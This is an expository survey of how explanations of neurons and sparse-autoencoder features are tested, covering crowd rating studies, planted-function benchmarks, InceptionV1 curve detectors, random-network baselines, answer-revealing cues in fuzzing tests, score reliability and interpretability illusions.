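| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The starting probability can be the same for every image (the researchers used 5%), or it can be SigLIP's guess for that image. With SigLIP's guesses, this method needed about a third as many ratings per image. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The estimates are still rough. In a test with known labels, the expected error for a study of this size was about 20% of the true correlation when SigLIP's guesses were used as starting probabilities, and 25% when they weren't.

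### How explanation methods ranked

The main study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Three of the methods were CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists, limited here to one concept per neuron. The other two use large language models. Describe-and-Dissect summarizes a neuron's strongest images, and MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test its ideas. These are the average correlations, calculated with each type of starting probability:

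| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP's guesses | ResNet-50, 5% for all | Transformer, SigLIP's guesses | Transformer, 5% for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted list, one concept | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The weighted-list method came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. The language-model methods focused on the images that activated the neuron most strongly and often produced descriptions that were too specific.

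However, the winning method had an advantage because it uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, and SigLIP's guesses are also part of the scores in two of the columns. When every image had the same starting probability, the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant in either network. Two of the paper's authors, Oikarinen and Weng, also developed the winning method.

A separate test that used no ratings supports the ranking. The researchers used each method's explanations to find neurons that might recognize classes from other datasets. For the ten classes in one dataset, the neurons chosen with the weighted-list method averaged an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect.

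The best score in the table, a correlation of 0.25, corresponds to only about 6% of the variance. Some individual neurons scored much higher, such as one in the transformer that responds to mountain goats, with a correlation above 0.5.

The raters often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer. Vague explanations probably account for part of this, but in the earlier test with clear concepts, crowd workers still reached only 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77. The results of a crowd study therefore depend on the raters' care and knowledge as well as on the explanation. SigLIP without human ratings had only about 15% more error than the human study.

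### Predicting activations without a written explanation

A low score in these studies could mean that the explanation is bad or that the neuron has no role that anyone could describe. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores based on written explanations make it hard to tell which is the case. One solution is to show people examples of a unit's behaviour and have them predict what it will do next, without giving them a written explanation.

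Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could predict the activations of 767 units in nine image models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. They then saw two new images and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. The score was the share of correct choices. The study collected over 130,000 responses.

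Participants were right about 80% of the time when they saw real photographs as examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer and larger models were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, a model from 2014. Synthetic images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped less than photographs did.

These results came from an easy version of the task, in which the new images were among those that activated the unit most strongly and most weakly in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations, performance fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. They considered this a fair test because a unit's activations form a single smooth distribution, with no separate group of very high values. But a smooth distribution doesn't show that strong and weak activations have the same cause. The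 ResNet-50 neuron that responds most strongly to snow also responds more weakly to dogs, so its strongest examples would be a poor guide to the rest.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed another weakness of the task with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which should provide little information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could apparently rule out one of the new images because it resembled the weakly activating examples.

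The new baselines reverse the ranking of the two models. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and the transformer is 26 or 27.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that don't offer a choice between images, and used them to study SAE features in six vision transformers. In one task, participants saw examples of a feature and clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers then measured how well each description matched the images that activated the feature most strongly, and how much participants agreed with each other.

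A click scored 0.5 if it landed on a spot with average activation for that image, and 1 if it landed on the spot with the highest activation. The median score was 0.86 for a model trained to classify labelled images, and between 0.71 and 0.80 for four general-purpose models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. People did better on models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas.

The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks don't always average 0.5. If activation is above average on only a fifth of an image, random clicks average 0.35. This discrepancy makes features with small active areas look harder to understand than they are, so it can't explain why people did better on those features.

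Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicking and for agreement between descriptions. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because people who see the same misleading examples may well make the same mistake, and so may several language models.

### Hiding a known function

Researchers can avoid relying on human judgement by testing an explanation method on functions they have written themselves. The known classes of last-layer neurons, used in earlier tests, offer a similar check, but only for one kind of role. OpenAI's neuron project included 19 artificial neurons as puzzles. *FIND* extended the idea to more than 2,000 functions of several types:

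- Numeric functions include straight lines and waves. Some have added noise or a range in which the normal rule doesn't apply.
- String functions change text, for example by reversing a word or replacing one letter with another.
- Concept functions return a high value for words related to a topic, such as plants. Sixty of them respond to either of two topics, like a polysemantic neuron.
- Fact functions return facts such as a country's capital, sometimes with exceptions, such as "undefined" for every country in South America.

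For the last two types, the language model Vicuna-13B produces the function's outputs by following written instructions. It did this fairly reliably, with concept functions returning an average of 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones.

The method under test can run a function on any input but can't see its definition. In one example, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with random words and found that "car" returned 0.98. It then tried other vehicles, including "bus" (0.98), "bicycle" (0.41), "train" (0.13) and "helicopter" (0.001), and concluded that the function responded to ground vehicles.

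Some tests required GPT-4 to write code that reproduced the function. In others, a second model read GPT-4's description and chose which of three examples fitted it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4's success rates in 2023 were:

| Functions | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 0.33 |
| String | Code | 0.23 |
| String | Description | 0.82 |
| Concept | Description | 0.56 |
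| Fact | Description | 0.78 |

Overall, GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models are far more capable, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the benchmark's findings about how to test explanations are still useful. For string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.82 when its description only had to pick out the right example, but 0.23 when its code had to produce the right output. A description can rule out unrelated examples without specifying what the function does.

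GPT-4 also had trouble finding informative inputs. It tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*. When the researchers gave it ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept, its success rate on concept functions rose from 0.56 to 0.89. For a real neuron, the dataset examples that activate it most strongly can serve as the starting inputs.

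Knowing the correct answer also doesn't guarantee a good score. One numeric function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4's own measurements showed this, but its code placed the drop between −6 and 0. *FIND* scores numeric functions with

error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

where f is the real function and g is the reconstruction. An error below 0.1 counts as a success. On evenly spaced inputs from −128 to 128, GPT-4's code has an error of about 0.04, so it would pass. The drop is the only interesting thing about this function, but it takes up so little of the range that misplacing it hardly affects the score.

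Planted functions may also be easier to explain than real neurons. People wrote *FIND*'s functions from short definitions, so each has a short correct description. A real neuron might have ten overlapping roles of different strengths, or none that anyone has a word for. A method that fails on planted functions is therefore unlikely to be reliable on real neurons, but success on planted functions is much weaker evidence that a method is reliable on real ones.

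### Ten neurons that detect curves

The most thorough studies of real neurons concern a small family in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued that ten neurons in an early layer detect curves, each at a different angle. They wanted to show that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that often accompanies curves, that they respond to many kinds of curve, and that they have no other important role.

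They began by generating images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. The images always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. These images are good evidence about what can activate the neurons, but they are unnatural and show only what activates the neurons most strongly.

The researchers therefore looked at natural images from across the full activation range of neuron 379. Strong activations came from clear curves at the neuron's preferred angle, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines. The most negative values, measured before the nonlinear function was applied, came from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

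Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly were of clocks. Raters in a typical crowd study might well have agreed on the label "clocks". To find out which part of each image mattered, the researchers traced the neuron's value back to the neurons in the previous layer that contributed to it. These contributions came from the curved edges.

One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups matched different activation levels well, but the neuron was active on many images that he hadn't labelled as curves. With each image weighted by its activation and by how common that activation was, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

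Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the neuron by accident. They traced the neuron's value on many of these images and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but treating the neuron as correct whenever its value conflicts with a person's label makes the explanation hard to disprove. The tracing method also isn't fully independent, because some neurons in the previous layer detect curves too.

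Artificial images avoid the labelling problem because the researchers know what they have drawn. They varied the angle and radius of simple curves and recorded each neuron's activation. Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for natural images. Changing the colour made little difference, which supports the claim that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve.

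The researchers also drew angles to check whether the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated the neurons, but less than curves did, and activation increased as the corners became rounder. Barely visible changes in angle or radius could also change the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is therefore a good summary of the neurons' behaviour but doesn't predict their exact activation.

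Rotating the images showed that each neuron is most active at one angle, and that as one becomes less active, the next becomes more active. Together they cover most angles, and neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill the few gaps. Gorton (2024) later used SAEs in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* to find additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the individual neurons. An account of only the original ten neurons is therefore accurate but incomplete.

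In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers worked out how the network builds its curve detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges. They then used the same ideas to set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, with no training. Its curve neurons had roughly the same activations as the real ones across a range of angles and radii, although they handled colours and textures less well.

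Unlike the other experiments, writing the weights by hand tests whether researchers know how a network could detect curves. A person can recognize curves in the images that activate a neuron most strongly without knowing this. Working weights require a complete procedure, and any missing step shows up as a difference in behaviour. The difference in colours and textures showed that the hand-written version left out part of what the real neurons do.

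Few neurons are likely to get this much attention. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. These neurons are also convenient to study because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. A neuron that responds to sarcasm, for instance, would be much harder to test with artificial examples or to rebuild by hand.

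## High scores that say little about the explanation

Few neurons will ever get as much attention as the curve detectors, so for most units an automatic test is the only evidence that an explanation is right. But a high score can have other causes. The unit may respond to something so simple that units in an untrained network respond to it too. The test's design may reveal the answers, or the sample of texts may happen to favor the explanation.

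Most studies of these problems score SAE features rather than neurons. Their findings about tests should largely apply to neurons too, because researchers use the same tests for both. Their findings about untrained networks are less certain to apply, because SAE training favours units that respond to one thing, and nothing in an untrained network favours such neurons.

### Explanation scores for untrained networks

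An untrained network has random weights and can't do anything useful, so high scores for its units would be a warning sign. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on such networks and scored explanations of the resulting features. They used the Pythia family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

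- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", with the weights it had before training began
- a re-randomized model, in which random numbers replace all the trained weights but keep the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- a re-randomized model that keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the matching weights at the output
- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that "dog" never looks the same twice

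For each SAE, they had Llama 3.1 70B write and score explanations of 100 random features. Their main measure was the AUC on fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Detection results were similar. In most settings, the explained variance of the SAEs was also closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

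The scores did separate trained from random networks in some cases. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on single-layer transformers, where explanation scores distinguished the two well, and on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

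The scores also did not reflect some large differences between SAEs. For Pythia-1B, the researchers trained very small SAEs with only four active features per token. These were clearly worse at reproducing the model's activations, but their explanations scored about as well as those of the normal SAEs. Training an SAE on only a million tokens did lower the scores, especially in later layers.

A related experiment randomizes the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs with random feature directions score close to fully trained ones, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026). Van der Ben and colleagues also cite *Sanity Checks* for the finding that an SAE can do well on reconstruction and sparsity but detect only a small subset of the true features.

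### What random networks pass on

The features of the random networks were mostly simple. One feature in a step-0 model was active on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". Features in the re-randomized models responded to "small" and "tasks".

Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i, across the examples that activate the feature most strongly. The entropy H is 0 if the feature is active on a single token and about 2.3 if its activation is spread evenly over ten. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but tended to stay low in the random models.

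In the random networks, features with higher entropy, meaning those active on a wider range of tokens, generally had lower scores. Only the trained network had high-entropy features that still matched their explanations well. A high score is therefore better evidence of learning if the unit responds to many different tokens.

A defender of the scores could reply that the explanations of the random features may be perfectly correct. If a feature is active on "papers" and its explanation mentions the word "papers", it deserves a high score. The network didn't need training to produce this feature, because the structure was already present in the text. Suppose that the network's input is

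x = Dz + noise

where z is a long list showing which words or concepts are present (nearly all zeros), and each column of D is the vector for one of them. Multiplying x by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The vectors have changed, but the list z has not, so an SAE can still detect the same words. The control prevents this because its tokens have no consistent vectors. Real networks also contain nonlinear functions, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence from small examples that random networks with these functions can even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes.

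If this reply is right, the high scores are correct, but they show only that an explanation predicts when a feature is active, not that the model learned the feature or uses it.

The results may be different for neurons, which Heap and colleagues didn't score individually. A neuron in an untrained network has random input weights, so it should respond to an arbitrary mixture of words, and one short explanation would rarely cover them all. But a test limited to the examples that activate the neuron most strongly might contain only the few words that best match its weights, and an explanation that listed those words could score well.

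### Marks that reveal the answers

Chen looked at whether someone could pass the tests without seeing the explanation or the text. He mainly used fuzzing test results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. Each test of a GPT-2 Small feature has 25 passages of 17 tokens, and the feature is active on 20 of them and inactive on five.

The software places the marks in different ways:

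- In an activating passage, it marks every token on which the activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum.
- In a non-activating passage, it marks n random tokens. The number n is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up.

Suppose a feature is active on four tokens in each activating passage, but only two reach 30% of the maximum. Every activating passage then has two marks and every non-activating passage has four. Anyone who noticed this could answer every question correctly by counting marks. In the real tests, activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones had 3.6.

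Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the website's scoring software. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 tests, which is good evidence that it is correct. These are the results for 500 random features:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the explanation and the text | 0.838 |
| "Yes" unless the passage has exactly n marks | 0.969 |
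| "Yes" if the passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the test | 0.905 |
| "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 |

The rule that scored 0.969 has an advantage because it is given n. The rule below it needs only the marks, but Chen thought of it after seeing the data. Chen fixed this rule before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. Only 27 tests were available for Gemma 2 2B. On those, the rule given n scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794, but there were too few tests to tell whether the other counting rule beat the language models.

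The rule about the middle token works because Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage around the token with the highest activation. That token is the ninth of 17 in 91% of cases. This also affects simulation, where a program could predict 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others. If no other token is ever active, the correlation is

r = √((1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²))

Here π is the share of tokens that are in the middle (1/17), and κ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activations divided by their mean. If 20 passages have equally strong peaks and five have none, κ is 0.5 and r is 0.89. On the real passages, this prediction had an average correlation of 0.73 without using any explanation.

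By default, the current version of EleutherAI's scoring software no longer centres the passages, but it always marks the same position in non-activating ones. Chen built passages by the same method, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978 on them. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses detection without marks, so no rule about marks can work there.

### Whether language models use these cues

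A language model may not use a cue that is present in the test. Chen found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if the middle token had no mark. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks.

Chen then removed the cues by giving each non-activating passage the same pattern of marks as an activating one. The rules' score fell to about 0.50, which is chance. Llama's score changed by only 0.001, so its accuracy in this test evidently didn't come from counting marks, even though counting would have worked better than reading.

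Specially trained models may behave differently. Chen trained a small text model to predict which tokens would be active in Neuronpedia's passages. With the explanations, it reached a correlation of 0.53 on new features. An identical model that never saw an explanation reached 0.44, which is 83% as high. This is a reason to be cautious about trained simulators like the one Choi and colleagues built, although theirs used different passages.

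### Correlation between and within passages

Top-and-random sampling can reveal something too, because a simulator can get some credit just for telling a neuron's strongest passages from the random ones. Chen shows how to separate this credit from the credit for finding the right tokens:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

The terms are as follows:

- r_w is the correlation within passages, computed after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens.
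- r_b is the correlation between the passages' average activations and their average predictions.
- η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

Suppose that a test has two passages of four tokens. The neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 in one and 0, 0, 0, 0 in the other. Every simulator below correctly predicts zeros for the inactive passage:

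| Prediction for the active passage | Part within passages | Part between passages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1.000 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 0, 8, 0, 0 | −0.286 | 0.143 | −0.143 |

The prediction "2, 2, 2, 2" contains no information about which token matters, but it scores 0.378. This score equals η, and no prediction that is constant within each passage can score higher.

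Chen calculated η for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's project. Predictions based only on each passage's true average activation would have an average correlation of 0.288. GPT-4's simulations, which were based on the explanations, averaged 0.160. In OpenAI's files, each neuron's five strongest passages come first, and predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the rest gives 0.227.

These numbers show that a correlation of 0.2 or even 0.3 on such a test could come entirely from telling passages apart. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages or to their true averages, so this is not evidence that it cheated. Part of such a correlation is legitimate, because an explanation that correctly names the topic of the strongest passages should help a simulator recognize them. The effect is smaller for rarely active neurons. If five of ten 64-token passages each contain one equally active token,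 η is only about 0.09.

The split can change how researchers interpret a comparison. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations of the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's average correlation was 0.197, a lead of 0.037 over GPT-4. Only 0.010 of this lead came from within passages, and Jev had no lead on rank correlation.

### What the cues do not show

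Explanations affected the scores on text without these cues. For 49 features, Chen took 64-token passages from ordinary web text and placed the strongest token at a random position. Predicting activity on the middle token then gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations of other features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019.

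Jev's scores had been higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's passages, where the tokens are centred. When Chen varied the length and the centring separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring made almost no difference. Researchers therefore can't compare scores from tests with different passage lengths, even if neither test has a cue.

Chen also doesn't claim that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev's scores on the two kinds of passage had a rank correlation of 0.73, so features that did well on one tended to do well on the other. This is weak reassurance, because it covers only one scorer and 49 features. Chen tried to check whether the analysis could detect a ranking distorted by a cue, but the cue added for this purpose hardly changed the ranking.

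### How much the procedure matters

A test with no cues can still give a different result each time. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, using SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed the text collection, the random sample of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanations, and the explanations' wording. For comparison, they also scored three types of SAE.

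The table gives the percentage of the variation in scores that each choice accounts for, with Pythia first and Apertus second. (The paper's running text gives somewhat different figures for a few of these.)

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Random sample | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
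| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Type of SAE | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

A better score for a new type of SAE may therefore come from a difference in texts or samples. The percentages are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination of choices.

Some of the variation in scores between collections of texts may reflect real differences between the texts. A feature that responds to legal language could reasonably score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But the ten highest-scoring features also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text, so differences in content are a less convincing reason there.

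The section on predicting activations gave some of the study's reliability coefficients (the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features) for new wordings and new samples. These are the coefficients for a new explainer and a new collection of texts, again with Pythia first:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
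| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |

A low coefficient can mean that a test is noisy or that the features barely differ. The detection test used 20 passages, so one wrong answer changes the score by 0.05. When the researchers drew new samples, the standard deviation across features was also only about 0.05 or 0.06.

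A fairly high coefficient doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. With a new explainer, detection had a coefficient of 0.75 for Pythia, but the reported overlap implies that the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. When only the wording changed, the lists typically shared nine. Many features have identical or nearly identical detection scores, so a single answer can move a feature into or out of the top ten.

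### A closer look at the random samples

In the most striking example, feature 2208 in Pythia, five random samples led to almost the same explanation each time, about algebraic equations and mathematical expressions. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The explanation hardly changed, so it can't be the reason the simulation scores differed. Comparing the wording of explanations therefore can't replace repeating the test.

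The simulation results need some care, though. Averages were steady under most conditions, but Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five samples. With 239 features, chance differences between independent samples should change the average by only a few hundredths. Apertus's averages rose and fell in the same order across the five samples. Something about each sample, such as which of the strongest examples it included, apparently shifted the scores of most features together.

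A shift like this lowers the reliability coefficient, so the share of variation due to sampling may be specific to this set-up. But the shift wouldn't change the order of the features, and the top-ten lists still overlapped no more than expected by chance. The shift alone therefore doesn't explain why individual scores were unstable.

The simulation prompt printed in the paper also calls for one number per text, whereas OpenAI's method predicts one for every token. A correlation based on a few texts is likely to be less stable than one based on hundreds of tokens. The study used only one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to all other models and layers.

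Chen points out that repeating a test won't expose a cue present in every version, because such a cue adds no variation between versions. A score based on counting marks could therefore be perfectly reliable without measuring anything about the explanation.

### Faults of the unit and faults of the explanation

Low scores are ambiguous as well. The explanation may have missed a clear pattern, or the unit may have no clear pattern to describe. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a tool that helps researchers distinguish these cases. It sorts SAE features into five categories:

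| Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing |
| Missed syntax | The explanation leaves out a pattern in the tokens, such as a shared prefix |
| Missed context | The explanation leaves out a shared topic, field or tone |
| Noisy activation | The feature's examples have nothing in common |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no meaningful boundary between them |

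A better prompt might fix an explanation that missed some context, but no prompt can produce a good explanation of a feature whose examples have nothing in common.

The researchers set up the tool for 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has 20 activating examples from across its activation range and three explanations, written by models from Meta, OpenAI and Google. Each explanation has a fuzzing score, a detection score and a score for how similar in meaning it is to the activating examples.

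The user starts by comparing pairs of similar features to find concepts that the SAE has split arbitrarily. In one pair, both features were active on tokens that begin with "sta". The comparison has to come first because each half of a split concept can look fine on its own. The user then checks whether the explanations fit the examples, and finally decides what went wrong where they don't. A program learns from these decisions and suggests categories for features that nobody has inspected.

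The tool also measures how much the three explanations agree. It breaks them into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and gives more weight to groups with phrases from more explainers. Suppose each explanation has two phrases, and all three mention absence, two mention legal documents, and one mentions dates. The agreement score is then 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several models may agree because they share a bias, so they also use scores and human judgement. But one of the three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, is also the scorer, and fuzzing may contain cues like the ones Chen found. The user's own reading of the examples is therefore the most independent evidence in the process.

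Most of these categories also make sense for neurons. "Noisy activation" would need the most care, because a polysemantic neuron's examples can look unrelated even if they fall into a few clear groups. A researcher would have to look for such groups before concluding that the neuron has no pattern.

### Controls for an explanation score

These studies justify four controls, which all work for neurons as well as SAE features:

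- Random models. Researchers can score units from a copy of the model with random weights of the same overall size. If these units score as well as the real ones, the scores aren't evidence of anything the model learned.
- Shuffled explanations. Each unit gets an explanation that belongs to another unit. In Chen's detection test on 50 features, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50, which is pure guessing. Explanations of similar units make this control harder to pass.
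- Rules that ignore the explanation. Researchers can report the best score that anyone could get from the positions of tokens, the marks or the order of the passages. It is better still to remove the cues, by cutting passages at random positions and using the same patterns of marks for activating and non-activating passages.
- Repeated samples. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with new random samples. They suggest treating the scores with caution if the reliability is below 0.5, or if the lists of best units overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Five samples for 239 Pythia features took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

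Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation, and a shuffled explanation's score does not. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the explanations clearly made a difference. Jev would still fail this strict standard, because a rule that ignores the explanations and lists the five strongest passages first scored 0.227. Shuffling the explanations tests more directly whether they matter, but the simple rule's higher score shows that 0.197 means little by itself.

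## Whether a good fit holds on new inputs and reveals the computation

If an explanation passes all the controls in the previous section, its high score comes from the explanation itself. Researchers usually also want to conclude that the explanation fits inputs they didn't test and helps explain how the network computes its answers, but a close fit on the tested inputs guarantees neither.

### One neuron, three meanings

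Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They call each entry in this vector a neuron, although it is part of a layer's output and not a unit with its own nonlinear function. For each neuron, they looked for the sentences with the highest activations in several collections of text. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection:

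| Collection | What the strongest sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

A researcher who used only Quora questions would probably have called this a neuron for song meanings. Testing that explanation on more Quora questions might well have confirmed it.

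To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's strongest sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. Random directions in the vector space, which mix all 768 numbers arbitrarily, produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%). Across four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. The sample was small (25 sets from neurons).

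Bolukbasi and colleagues found that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's vector space and that similar sentences are close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Towns on a map follow the same pattern, since France and Spain occupy different areas and neighbouring towns resemble each other. The easternmost towns in France are all in Corsica, and the easternmost towns in Spain are all on Menorca. Someone who looked only at French towns might conclude that "east" means "Corsican".

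Some patterns did carry over between collections. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of word-neuron pairs within a single collection, and for 7.4% of pairs in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing explanations on several datasets. Pooling the datasets may not be enough, because for most pairs, a neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset were all higher than its ten highest in the other. The strongest examples in the pool could therefore all come from one dataset. Scoring each dataset separately avoids this.

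Some neurons may be less vulnerable to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, as the " an" neuron does, and argues that they probably behave consistently across contexts. The study's strongest examples came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

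### Simplified models that fail on new structures

Explanations based on a few strong examples are easy to criticise because they may not hold on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem with simplifications that reproduced a model's behaviour almost perfectly on familiar inputs.

The researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which it does with attention. The current token has a "query" vector, each earlier token has a "key" vector, and the model attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query.

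The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most in 1,000 training examples. They then compared the simplified model with the original on three kinds of new string:

- On familiar structures with different bracket types, such as "[ ]" after training on "( ) { }", four dimensions were enough to make nearly 100% of the predictions match.
- On new structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.
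- On strings with deeper nesting than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions did badly at some depths, such as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

The main directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is enough for most familiar strings, but the model relies on finer distinctions for unfamiliar ones, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the model.

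Another simplification, which directed all attention to the single best-matching token, had the opposite fault. It closely matched the original model on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. An explanation can therefore hold on several new kinds of input and still fail on another.

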